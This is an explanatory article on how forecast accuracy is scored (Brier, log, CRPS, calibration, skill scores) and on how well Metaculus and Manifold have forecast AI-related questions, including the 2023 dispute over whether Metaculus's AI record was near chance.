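# How accurate prediction platforms have been on questions about AI

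## What do the platforms record, and how is a forecast scored?

Prediction platforms are websites that gather forecasts from many people and combine them into one public probability for each event. Questions about artificial intelligence (AI) ask, for example, whether a model will reach a given score on a benchmark (a standard test of ability) before some date, or when a company will release its next model. Most of these questions eventually get an answer, and anyone can then compare it with the probability the platform showed. The same forecasts can score very well or very badly depending on which day's probability the scorer uses and what kinds of questions are in the sample.

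### Five platforms

Instead of trading, Metaculus users enter a probability, or a whole distribution if the question asks for a number or a date. Metaculus combines these forecasts into the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. Users mostly earn reputation, through scores and rankings, though some tournaments pay cash. Until November 2024 the site also maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with a good record and pushed the result towards 0 or 1.

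The other four platforms are markets. On Manifold, people bet mana, a play currency that can't be turned into cash. Each account starts with 1,000 mana, and any user can open a market on almost anything. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet real money. Hypermind's traders use play money, but they get no refill if they lose it, and the best performers share yearly cash prizes. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 markets that ran on Hypermind's own site from 2014 to 2026, for which the prizes totalled €72,000.

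### From question to resolution

On Metaculus, any user can propose a question. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit the wording, and the finished criteria work much like a contract between the site and its forecasters. The question takes forecasts until its close date and later receives a resolution, an official ruling on the answer that only administrators can issue. Binary questions resolve to yes or no, and continuous questions resolve to a number or a date.

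Metaculus closes some questions without an answer and doesn't score any forecasts on them. It labels these questions "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them. Before April 2023, it used "Ambiguous" for both.

The prediction markets differ in who decides the outcome. On Manifold, the person who created the market resolves it using their own judgement, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases. The creator can also resolve it to a percentage between no and yes. Only moderators and staff can annul a market, which the site shows as N/A. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. The proposal stands if nobody objects within two hours. After two successful objections, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the outcome, and Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* lists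 "Unknown / 50-50" as one of their options. Kalshi decides outcomes itself, using a data source that it names in advance in each contract's terms, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*.

A market that pays out 50-50, or at some other fraction, has no yes-or-no outcome to compare the forecast with, so the scorer must drop it or choose a rule for scoring it. Trading can also continue after the event. Kalshi often waits for an official agency to publish its figures, and it warns in its *Market FAQs* that a market may stay open after the event appears to have occurred. A price from those last hours largely reflects news of the outcome, so counting it as a forecast makes the market look better at forecasting than it is.

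### How a price becomes a probability

A winning share on Polymarket or Kalshi pays $1 and a losing share pays nothing, so a Yes share is worth p dollars on average to somebody who believes the event has probability p. People who think the price is too low have a reason to buy, which pushes it up, and people who think it is too high have a reason to sell. In Manifold's example, a buyer who pays 50 cents when the true chance is 60% earns an average of 10 cents per share. This works only if some traders have enough to gain, which may not be true in a quiet market.

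Scoring a market's forecast also requires a definite price. A market has a highest offer to buy (the bid) and a lowest offer to sell (the ask), and Polymarket displays the midpoint, so a bid of $0.34 and an ask of $0.40 appear as 37%. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the page shows the price of the last trade instead, which may be old if the market has little trading. The "market probability" on an obscure AI question can therefore represent a fairly broad range of prices, or one person's view from some time ago.

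### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of yes on question i, oᵢ is 1 if the question resolved yes and 0 if it resolved no, and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 however the questions resolve, and one who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average, according to Metaculus. Some reports add the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the score. Servan-Schreiber reports 0.249 for Hypermind's binary markets on that doubled scale, about half the 0.5 that a forecaster who always says 50% would score.

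The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Call that probability q:

Log score = ln(q)

Higher is better here. The best possible score is 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, and the worst is minus infinity.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes. If she believes p but states r, her expected Brier score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Only the second term depends on what she states, and it is zero only when r equals p, so that is where her expected score is lowest, and therefore best. Some plausible rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards people a score equal to the probability they put on the correct answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, someone who honestly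 says 17% earns 0.72 on average, while someone who exaggerates and says 5% earns 0.80.

In an invented example, three people forecast whether any AI model will score at least 90% on a certain mathematics benchmark before 1 July. They give probabilities of 50%, 70% and 95%.

| Forecast of yes | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Log score if yes | Log score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
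| 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.903 | −0.05 | −3.00 |

If the answer is yes, the bold forecaster has the best score under both rules, though not by much over the 70% forecaster. If the answer is no, she has the worst score under both, and her penalty is relatively larger under the log rule. Her Brier score is 3.6 times that of the person who said 50%, while her log penalty is 4.3 times as large.

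The two scores also differ in how many correct forecasts it takes to make up for one miss and match the score from always saying 50%. For a forecaster who says 95% each time, it takes 2.6 under the Brier score and 3.6 under the log score. At 99.9%, it takes about 3 under the Brier score, which is the maximum, and 9 under the log score, which has no maximum. In a sample of 50 questions, a single miss at 99.9% worsens the average Brier score by 0.02 and the average log score by 0.14. With small sets of AI questions, one such miss can decide which of two forecasters scores better.

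Metaculus chose the log score partly because of this severity, since it wants forecasters to take care with probabilities below 10% and above 90%. It does limit the damage by capping binary forecasts at 0.1% and 99.9%. What its users see is a rescaled version, the Baseline score, on which saying 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100:

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ q)

On this scale, the forecaster who said 95% gets +93 if she is right and −332 if she is wrong. Metaculus also publishes a Peer score, which is the average difference between one person's log score and everybody else's on the same question. This is a sensible way to rank people, but it is of little use for judging how accurate the crowd was, because the Peer scores on a question add up to zero however badly everyone did.

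### Scoring a number or a date

Many AI questions have no yes or no. They ask for the top score on a benchmark at the end of the year, or for the date of a release, and the forecaster answers with a probability distribution over the possible values. The log score extends to this case by taking the logarithm of the probability density at the value that came true. The usual alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

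CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or lower, o is the actual result, and 1{o ≤ x} equals 1 if the result was x or lower and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be x or lower?", and the CRPS averages that score over every possible x in the range. Metaculus rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1, so that its CRPS figures and Brier scores are roughly comparable, and lower is better for both.

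The CRPS and the log score can rank the same two forecasts differently. Suppose the question is what the best benchmark score will be by December, on a scale from 0 to 100%. One forecaster has no idea and spreads her probability evenly over the whole range. Another spreads his evenly between 60% and 80%. The result is 90%. On the CRPS, where lower is better, the narrow forecast gets 0.167 and the wide one 0.243, because the narrow forecast was wrong but close. On the log score, where higher is better, the narrow forecast gets about −4.6 and the wide one 0. The narrow forecast avoids minus infinity only because Metaculus adds a thin layer of probability everywhere. The log score penalizes a near miss outside the stated range as heavily as a distant one.

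For example, Metaculus found that its two aggregates, the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction, did about equally well on continuous AI questions by CRPS, but the Community Prediction did better by log score. The proposed explanation was overconfidence, with the crowd's distributions already too narrow on the worst-scoring questions and the Metaculus Prediction narrowing them further.

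### Calibration

A set of forecasts is calibrated if events that the forecaster puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, events at 20% happen 20% of the time, and so on. To check, one sorts the forecasts into bins, say of five percentage points each, and compares the average forecast in a bin with the share of its questions that resolved yes. The average gap, with larger bins counting for more, is the calibration error:

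Calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |p̄ₖ − ōₖ|

Bin k holds nₖ of the N forecasts, their average is p̄ₖ, and the share that resolved yes is ōₖ.

Good calibration is compatible with knowing nothing about individual questions. Across Manifold about 36% of binary markets resolve yes, according to *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026). Somebody who answered 36% to every one of them would be perfectly calibrated and no help at all. The Brier score catches this, because it breaks into three parts (exactly so when all forecasts in a bin are identical):

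Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(p̄ₖ − ōₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second sum measures discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no. It is subtracted, so better discrimination lowers the score. The remaining term, ō(1 − ō), depends only on ō, the overall share of questions that resolve yes. The person who always says 36% has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so they score 0.23.

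I would be tidier if forecasting platforms resembled weather services, for which statisticians worked out this kind of decomposition.

These decompositions suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as whether it will rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that they are not easily applied when topics and time spans vary and people keep revising their forecasts. Prediction platforms have all of these features.

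Calibration analyses also differ in what they count as one forecast. Manifold's *Calibration* page draws its curve from a sample of about 90,000 trades, so a busy market is counted many times. Servan-Schreiber gives every market the same total weight in the main calibration analysis of Hypermind. Both choices are defensible, but the two curves measure slightly different things.

### The moment of scoring

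A question may be open for months, and its probability changes over that time. A forecast's horizon is the time between the forecast and the question's resolution, and forecasting is usually harder over a long horizon. In an invented example, a market stays open for 100 days and resolves yes at the end. Its price is 30% for the first 40 days, 60% for the next 40 and 95% for the last 20.

| When the scorer looks | Probability | Brier | Log score |
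|---|---|---|---|
| Three days after opening | 30% | 0.490 | −1.20 |
| Halfway, on day 50 | 60% | 0.160 | −0.51 |
| At resolution | 95% | 0.003 | −0.05 |
| All 100 days, time-weighted | varies | 0.261 | −0.70 |

A snapshot scores the forecast at one chosen moment. The time-weighted score averages the scores at every instant, which here gives 0.4 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.0025 = 0.261. A snapshot at resolution gives this market a nearly perfect 0.0025, but its time-weighted score is slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would earn. Both scores are valid, but the time-weighted score is more useful for judging how far to trust a probability on a random day, and a snapshot taken soon after opening is more useful for assessing early warning.

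Real figures shift in the same way. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an analysis of data from March 2023, cites a Brier score of 0.126 for the Community Prediction across all topics. A reader who looked up the same record on Metaculus found 0.092 using the page's default setting, which scores forecasts at resolution. The analysis used the "all times" setting.

Averaging over trades would give yet another Brier score, 0.067, if 80 of the invented market's 100 trades took place in the final rush and 10 in each earlier phase. But weighting by trades does not always make a market look more accurate. Manifold argues that its own trade-based method may understate accuracy, because other traders usually correct a large bad trade at once, so a price that hardly lasted still counts in the sample.

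Averaging the probabilities before scoring them is a different method, and it can distort calibration. Suppose many questions stand at 50% for half their lives, then move to 100% or 0% when the news arrives. The probabilities are right at every moment, but the lifetime average is 75% for every question that resolves yes and 25% for every question that resolves no. A calibration chart built on those averages would make the crowd look badly underconfident.

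AI questions often take the form "will X happen before 2030?", which also complicates scoring. Such questions can resolve yes on any day but can resolve no only at the end. If scoring stopped at resolution, a forecaster could game the score by predicting nearly 100% at first, when only a yes can end the question, and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging each user's scores over the whole scheduled period and counting each day after an early resolution as zero.

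Outside analysts seldom do the same. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* took snapshots of prices three days after a market opened, halfway between its creation and resolution, and three days before it resolved. Prices were too high by about 8 percentage points at the early snapshot, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near the end. But nobody could have known the midpoint in advance, because it depends on when the question resolved. A commenter objected that the analysis also excluded markets based on their final lifespan and number of traders, which were equally unknown at the time of the forecast. The author agreed but found the problem hard to fix, because Manifold overwrites a market's scheduled close date when the market resolves early.

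Comparisons between platforms need to score forecasts over the same dates. Otherwise, the site that kept its question open longer could score better because of easy forecasts in the last days. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* matched questions that appeared on both sites and scored only the period in which both were open.

### Base rates and skill

The base rate of a group of questions, b, is the share that resolve yes. A forecaster who knows only b and gives it as the probability for every question gets a Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for a base rate of 50%, 0.16 for 20%, and 0.09 for 10%. A platform that lists many questions that are unlikely to resolve yes will therefore have a low Brier score even if its users know nothing beyond the base rate.

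The remedy is to divide by what the base rate alone would have earned. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes skill scores as a way of expressing one Brier score relative to another, and with the base rate as the reference the formula is:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier / (b(1 − b))

A perfect forecaster scores 1. A score of 0 means the forecasts did no better than always stating the base rate, and a negative score means they did worse.

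*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* lists 6,082 markets on users' New Year's resolutions for 2024, of which 16.3% resolved yes, and 695 markets on NBA basketball, of which 45.6% did. Three days after the markets opened, the skill scores were −0.277 for the resolutions and 0.212 for basketball. The skill-score formula implies raw Brier scores of about 0.174 and 0.195. The resolution markets therefore look more accurate on the raw score, although a person who forecast 16% for all of them would have easily beaten the traders.

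Some skill scores use a reference other than the base rate. Servan-Schreiber compares Hypermind with chance, meaning equal probabilities for all outcomes, and reports a skill of 50.2% for binary markets. The choice of reference hardly matters when the base rate is near one half, but if the base rate is 10%, a forecaster who always says 10% has a skill of 64% against chance and zero against the base rate.

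The Brier skill score also has weaknesses. It compares forecasts with the base rate, which is known only after the questions have resolved, so the baseline has a little hindsight. The score also doesn't correct for difficulty. Suppose two sets of questions each have a base rate of 50%. In the first, the available evidence justifies 90% on half of the questions and 10% on the other half, and a forecaster who gives those probabilities can expect a Brier score of 0.09 and a skill score of 0.64. In the second, every question is a toss-up, and a forecaster who correctly gives 50% on each can expect a Brier score of 0.25 and a skill score of 0. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are intrinsically harder than many others. A low skill score on them would be equally consistent with that explanation and with the crowd being bad at forecasting AI.

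## How accurate has Metaculus been on AI questions?

In analyses from 2021 to 2023, the Community Prediction's Brier score on AI questions was between 0.20 and 0.24, depending on which questions were included and when they were scored. Its score across all topics was about 0.13. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so the crowd beat that baseline on AI questions, but not by much. People have disagreed about whether the difference is meaningful. There seems to be no newer score for AI questions alone.

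### Dillon's scores from 2021

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gathered 259 AI questions from Metaculus in 2021. Some came from the site's AI category and others from a separate AI section. Questions typically had 39 predictions in the AI category and 12 in the separate section when he scored them. He used the Community Prediction as it stood a quarter of the way from opening to closing. The answer is rarely obvious that early, and each question counts once regardless of how many forecasts it received.

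Dillon's binary sample had 41 resolved questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The horizons were short, with a median of 77 days. The crowd's Brier score was 0.2027. Dillon compared this with 0.2032, the score to expect if the crowd's probabilities were right, which is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, where p is the crowd's probability.

The close match between the expected and actual scores is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems. Suppose a crowd says 30% on half of its questions and 70% on the other half, and the events happen 20% and 60% of the time. Every forecast is 10 points too high, but the expected and actual scores are both 0.21, because the low forecasts score better than expected by as much as the high ones score worse. Dillon's comparison can reveal a crowd that is overconfident or underconfident overall, but it can miss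 one whose probabilities tend to be too high. His crowd may have had this bias, since only 11 of the 41 developments happened, fewer than it expected. Someone who had known that share in advance and said 27% every time would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd.

Metaculus did worse on the numeric questions. About half of the answers should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the forecast distribution, but only 2 of 16 did. If the intervals had been right and the questions unrelated, a result that poor would happen about once in 480 tries. Eight answers pointed to faster or less safe progress than forecast and eight to slower or safer progress, so the forecasters were overconfident but not consistently wrong in one direction. The two answers that fell within the range were both counts of papers published on a topic in a given year, which are fairly easy to project from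 past growth.

Some surprises had little to do with the state of AI research. On one question, bitcoin miners had driven up the price of graphics chips. On others, it seemed that nobody had attempted the task, or that researchers had met the technical target but hadn't submitted the result to a journal, which the question required.

### Grilo's scores from 2023

The argument began with a figure from Metaculus's own track-record page, which Vasco Grilo looked up in March 2023 using the setting that scores forecasts over a question's whole life. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.237 for the category "Artificial intelligence", against 0.126 for all questions. It calls the AI performance close to random because always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

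Grilo also recalculated the scores from forecast histories he downloaded, leaving out question groups (sets of related questions that share a page). The Community Prediction scored 0.230 for AI and 0.151 for all topics. About 36.5% of the binary questions in the AI category had resolved yes, and forecasting that base rate every time would have scored 0.232, so the Community Prediction was barely more accurate than the base rate. The Metaculus Prediction, the site's other aggregate at the time, did much better in the same category, with 0.168.

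A reader asked how the forecasts did long before the event, and Grilo replied with the scores at several horizons:

| Time before resolution | AI questions scored | Community Prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community Prediction, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

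A year ahead, the Community Prediction on AI questions scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The Metaculus Prediction scored better further ahead, probably because of which questions happened to be in the sample. A question can have a one-year-ahead score only if it was already open then, so each row covers a different and smaller set of questions. Across the whole site, long-running questions also resolve yes less often, which makes a low Brier score easier to get. Thirteen questions are too few to show that AI forecasts are more accurate further ahead.

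In April, Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, widened the sample to every category with AI in its name. The Brier scores again cover the whole life of each question:

| Category | Resolved binary questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 46 | 0.234 | 0.175 |
| AI and Machine Learning | 45 | 0.210 | 0.166 |
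| AI Milestones | 7 | 0.219 | 0.091 |
| AI ambiguity series | 7 | 0.203 | 0.051 |
| Any of these | 64 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| All topics | 1,735 | 0.127 | 0.122 |

The categories overlap heavily, which is why they add up to far more than 64.

The point of this second analysis was to compare the crowd with a rule that knows almost nothing. Grilo used Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a probability from a short record. If n earlier questions in the same categories had resolved when the new one appeared, and y of them had resolved yes, the forecast is:

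p = (1 + y) / (2 + n)

With no earlier questions the rule gives 50%, and with 3 yeses out of 10 it gives 33%. Unlike the base rate, it needs no hindsight. It scored 0.248 on the AI questions, so it was barely better than saying 50% and clearly worse than either Metaculus aggregate. (Grilo could apply it to only 56 of the 64 questions, because he again left out question groups.)

A second version started from the same number and moved in a straight line to 0 or 1, whichever was nearer, by the time the question closed. It imitated the way good forecasts become more confident as a deadline approaches, but without using any news. It scored 0.285, though on the seven questions of the ambiguity series it did far better than the Community Prediction, scoring 0.048 against 0.203.

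### The "near chance" dispute

Metaculus (2023) replied on 30 May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. The analysis covers 64 binary questions, on which 2,052 users made 10,497 forecasts, and 88 continuous questions, on which 1,114 users made 13,683. On the binary questions, the time-weighted average score was 0.207 for the Community Prediction and 0.182 for the Metaculus Prediction. Metaculus objected to the claim that such performance was "near chance" and said that the figure of 0.237 relied on a small subset of its AI questions.

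The difference between 0.237 and 0.207 comes mostly from the choice of categories. Grilo's March figure used only "Artificial intelligence", while Metaculus counted every question in at least one of four categories: "AI and Machine Learning", "Artificial Intelligence", "AI" and "Forecasting AI Progress". Grilo's April list was slightly different, but it also produced 64 questions and nearly the same score, 0.210. For the average to fall from 0.234 to 0.210, the 18 questions outside the original category must have averaged roughly 0.15.

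Calling the original category a "small subset" is an exaggeration, though, because it held 46 of the 64 binary questions. It looks small only next to all 152 AI questions, and 88 of those are continuous, so they have no Brier score.

By the time Metaculus replied, the two sides agreed on the crowd's score but disagreed about how to describe it. Metaculus points out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will, on average, score worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%. This is right, and it is a good reason not to treat a score of 0.25 as proof of bad forecasting. But Metaculus also argues that, since the data can't rule out perfect calibration, nobody can conclude that the crowd was near chance. That doesn't follow, because a forecaster who only ever states the base rate is perfectly calibrated too.

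Grilo's plain-language explanation of the score has the opposite fault. A forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.210 by giving 54.2% to every question that resolves yes and 45.8% to every question that resolves no, and Grilo remarks that replacing 50% with either number would seldom change a decision. But a crowd that gives 30% to events that happen 30% of the time also scores 0.21, and moving from 50% to 30% could easily change a decision. The average score alone can't distinguish a crowd that always leans slightly toward the correct outcome from one whose forecasts are informative and well calibrated.

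A fairer test is to compare the forecasts with predicting the base rate on every question. The two analyses of the 64 questions don't include that rate, but if it was also 36.5%, the Community Prediction had a skill score of about 0.11 and the Metaculus Prediction about 0.22. Both would be modest improvements over the base rate.

Part of the disagreement was about forecasts that nobody could score yet. Leong (2023) reported Metaculus's expected dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. One reader dismissed the dates as no more reliable than chance. Another asked what chance would mean here, since spreading the probability evenly over all future years would obviously be worse. The first reader meant a coin flip between one period and another. Grilo then posted scores by how far ahead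 the forecasts were made, but these could hardly settle the matter because only one AI question had a score from three years ahead. Metaculus warns that a good average across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any one question. Its AI questions include ones about export bans, funding for AI companies and the popularity of research fields, as well as what AI can do.

### Why the better aggregate did worse on numbers

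On continuous questions the order of the two aggregates reverses. Lower is better in both columns:

| | Binary questions (Brier) | Continuous questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

On binary questions, the Community Prediction improved by 17% on a baseline of a constant 50%. On continuous questions, it improved by 44% on a baseline distribution spread evenly over the question's range. Metaculus concludes that its forecasters did better on continuous questions than on binary ones.

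The even spread is a very weak baseline, however. In an invented example, a question asks for the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year, with a range from 0 to 100%. The record is already 70%, and the final answer is 80%. An even spread over the whole range gets a CRPS of 0.173. Someone who knows only the current record and spreads her probability evenly from 70% to 100% gets 0.033, which is four fifths lower. A 44% improvement is therefore compatible with fairly poor forecasts of what would happen next. It is also compatible with Dillon's finding that most answers fell outside the middle of the distribution, because a near miss adds little to the CRPS.

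Metaculus's numeric forecasts about AI have done worse on the stricter log score than its numeric forecasts overall. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that in a separate AI tournament with prize money, the Metaculus Prediction at closing time had an average log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site. A forecast that spread probability evenly would score 0.

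The reversal between the aggregates probably comes from extremising, which pushed the Metaculus Prediction towards greater confidence than the crowd's forecast. This helps when the crowd is underconfident. Forecasters often have different evidence for the same conclusion, and the median of their probabilities doesn't combine that evidence. If a crowd says 70% about events that happen 80% of the time, raising its forecast to 80% improves the expected Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16.

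The same step makes forecasts less accurate when the crowd is already too confident, as Metaculus found it was on the worst-scoring continuous AI questions. The loss was small on the CRPS, but on the log score the Community Prediction did better, at 0.969 to 0.842.

This explains the continuous results better than the binary ones. The Metaculus Prediction also gave more weight to users with good records, and none of the analyses separates that effect from extremising, so the improvement on binary AI questions could have come from either the weighting or the extremising.

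### Are AI questions harder, or did people forecast them badly?

Differences in base rates, time horizons and numbers of forecasters don't explain the gap between AI and other topics. About 36.5% of questions in Grilo's AI category resolved yes, compared with about 34% of binary questions in general. Relative to these base rates, Grilo's recalculated scores give a skill of about 0.01 for AI and 0.33 for all topics. The Community Prediction was less accurate on AI at every horizon in Grilo's comparison. AI questions also had more forecasters on average, with 104 compared with 88 for questions in general.

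The Community Prediction improved much less while questions were open on AI than on all topics, which is one sign that the AI questions were really difficult. On all topics, it scored 0.160 a tenth of the way through a question's life and averaged 0.127 over the whole of it. On AI questions, the figures were 0.226 and 0.210. If forecasters had merely started with a mistaken view, they should have corrected it as news came in. Even at resolution, the score on AI questions was 0.198, more than twice the figure for all topics. Decisive news about AI may tend to come suddenly, as when a laboratory publishes a new result, or more of these questions may have closed long before anyone knew the answer.

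But difficulty can't fully explain the shortfall on AI, because the Metaculus Prediction did better with forecasts from the same users. In Grilo's April figures, the gap between AI and all topics is 0.083 for the Community Prediction and 0.038 for the Metaculus Prediction. In Metaculus's reply, the gaps are 0.080 and 0.060. (Grilo gives the Metaculus Prediction's score on AI as 0.160 and Metaculus gives it as 0.182, and neither explains the difference.) With only 64 questions, luck may have played a part. Taken at face value, though, somewhere between a quarter and half of the Community Prediction's shortfall on AI came from the way it combined forecasts, and was avoidable.

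AI questions may attract many enthusiasts with poor judgement, whose forecasts the Metaculus Prediction then discounted. Grilo suggested a version of this idea after finding that, among 33 AI questions, those with more predictions tended to have worse scores (correlation 0.32, p = 0.07). There was no such pattern across all topics. The evidence is weak, and it has another explanation. Dillon noted in the comments that people revise their forecasts most when new facts emerge, and that questions with surprising news are hard to predict almost by definition.

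It is unknown how much of the remaining gap was avoidable. Finding out would require better forecasts on the same questions from people who didn't yet know the answers.

### Since 2023

All of these AI scores come from questions that had resolved by May 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Metaculus has published a good deal of scoring since then, but most of it measures how well AI systems forecast events rather than how well people forecast AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) brings together 11 of these analyses, from October 2024 to May 2026.

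Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, from the most recent scored tournament, cover 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. Some were about AI companies, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March, but the published scores again combine these with questions on elections, petrol prices and sport. The same report gives the Community Prediction an average Peer score of 14.8 on the main site, high enough for the top 10 of the leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. That is a strong result relative to other Metaculus users, but it doesn't show how accurate any of them were about AI.

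*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports newer Brier scores for the Community Prediction on binary questions in general, 0.084 on 568 resolved questions and 0.100 on a stricter selection of 414. The three language models in the comparison scored between 0.161 and 0.183 on the full set. None of these figures is specific to AI questions, and the older results show why they can't simply be applied to AI questions, since the Community Prediction also looked good on the site as a whole in 2023.

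Since the site retired the Metaculus Prediction, its visitors also no longer see the aggregate that had the better record on binary AI questions.

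## How do Manifold's AI markets compare with its other markets?

On Manifold, AI markets have been about as accurate as markets on the typical topic, after allowing for base rates. Traders did worse on AI than on US politics at every stage. Early in a market's life, they did about as well on AI as on sports, and later they did better on AI. Metaculus users did much worse on AI than on other topics, but the Metaculus sample is far smaller, with 64 binary questions compared with Manifold's 4,215 AI markets. All the topic scores are provisional because they come from one analysis with a serious flaw.

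### Scores by topic

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* covers all resolved binary markets on the site except annulled ones and those that lasted less than seven days or had fewer than three traders. The limits on duration and traders cut the total by about a third. The table gives each topic's Brier skill score three days after markets opened (early), halfway to resolution, and three days before resolution (late). A score of 0 means the markets were no more accurate than the base rate.

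| Topic | Markets | Resolved yes | Skill, early | Skill, midpoint | Skill, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| ChatGPT | 333 | 36.6% | 0.305 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| Large language models | 316 | 33.5% | 0.113 | 0.323 | 0.667 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
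| Mathematics | 400 | 34.7% | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| Sports | 3,412 | 41.3% | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.517 |

Topics are tags, and a market can have several, so the rows overlap. In the full list of the 100 tags with the most markets, AI ranks 42nd by early skill, about 60th at the midpoint and about 50th near the end.

To turn a skill score back into a Brier score, one rearranges the formula for skill, where b is the base rate:

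Brier = (1 − skill) × b(1 − b)

For AI, b is 0.318, so b(1 − b) is 0.318 × 0.682 = 0.217. That is what somebody would have scored by saying 31.8% on every AI market. The traders' own scores follow:

- Early: (1 − 0.165) × 0.217 = 0.181
- Midpoint: (1 − 0.312) × 0.217 = 0.149
- Late: (1 − 0.637) × 0.217 = 0.079

Three days after opening, then, the traders had improved on the base rate by only 0.036. By the last snapshot the improvement was 0.138.

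The same conversion gives US politics markets 0.171, 0.142 and 0.075. They are clearly more accurate than AI markets at the start, but the difference has nearly disappeared by the end. Sports markets score 0.201, 0.173 and 0.117, and they compare worse with AI markets at the end than at the start. This is probably because a match stays uncertain until the teams have played, while an AI market near its deadline often has a fairly obvious answer.

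The analysis calls it a mystery that ChatGPT is near the top of the list (third by early skill) and AI safety near the bottom (80th). Much of the gap comes from different base rates. Traders' errors were almost the same size on both topics, with an early Brier score of 0.161 for ChatGPT and 0.164 for AI safety. But always predicting the base rate would have scored 0.184 on the AI safety markets (at 24.4%) and 0.232 on the ChatGPT ones (at 36.6%), so traders on AI safety had a much harder baseline to beat.

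Scores for the smaller tags are also noisy. If the squared errors within a tag have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is plausible, the skill score of a tag with 316 markets has a standard error of about 0.05, compared with less than 0.02 for the AI tag as a whole. The early difference between large language models and AI in general could therefore easily be due to chance. No tag cleanly separates questions about what AI systems can do from company news. The "technical AI timelines" tag probably comes closest to covering only what AI systems can do, and its scores are only slightly below those for AI overall.

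Mathematics is an outlier. Traders barely beat the base rate even at the midpoint, and their late Brier score was 0.137. Competition mathematics, a separate tag with 359 markets, did almost as badly, with skill scores of 0.089, 0.185 and 0.412. The author had expected mathematics to have the least irreducible uncertainty of any topic. That may be right about whether a theorem holds, but not about whether anyone will prove it by a given date.

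### Busy and quiet markets

Each topic score averages popular and neglected markets together. Across all topics, skill was close to zero in the markets with the least trading. It improved with volume up to about 10,000 mana, mostly over the first 1,000, then levelled off or got slightly worse. Opus 5, the AI model that collected the data, suggested this was because the busiest markets were about inherently uncertain events such as elections and football tournaments. The topic scores don't support this, since elections were among the more predictable topics. A commenter suggested that more enjoyable markets attract more trades and are also harder to predict, but nobody has tested that.

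Manifold similarly says that, in its data, having more traders stops improving calibration somewhere between 10 and 20. Its calibration page gives an overall Brier score of 0.174, counting only markets with at least 15 traders and weighting them by trades. The AI markets' early and midpoint scores fall on either side of that figure, which suggests that the AI markets aren't drastically less accurate than the rest of the site.

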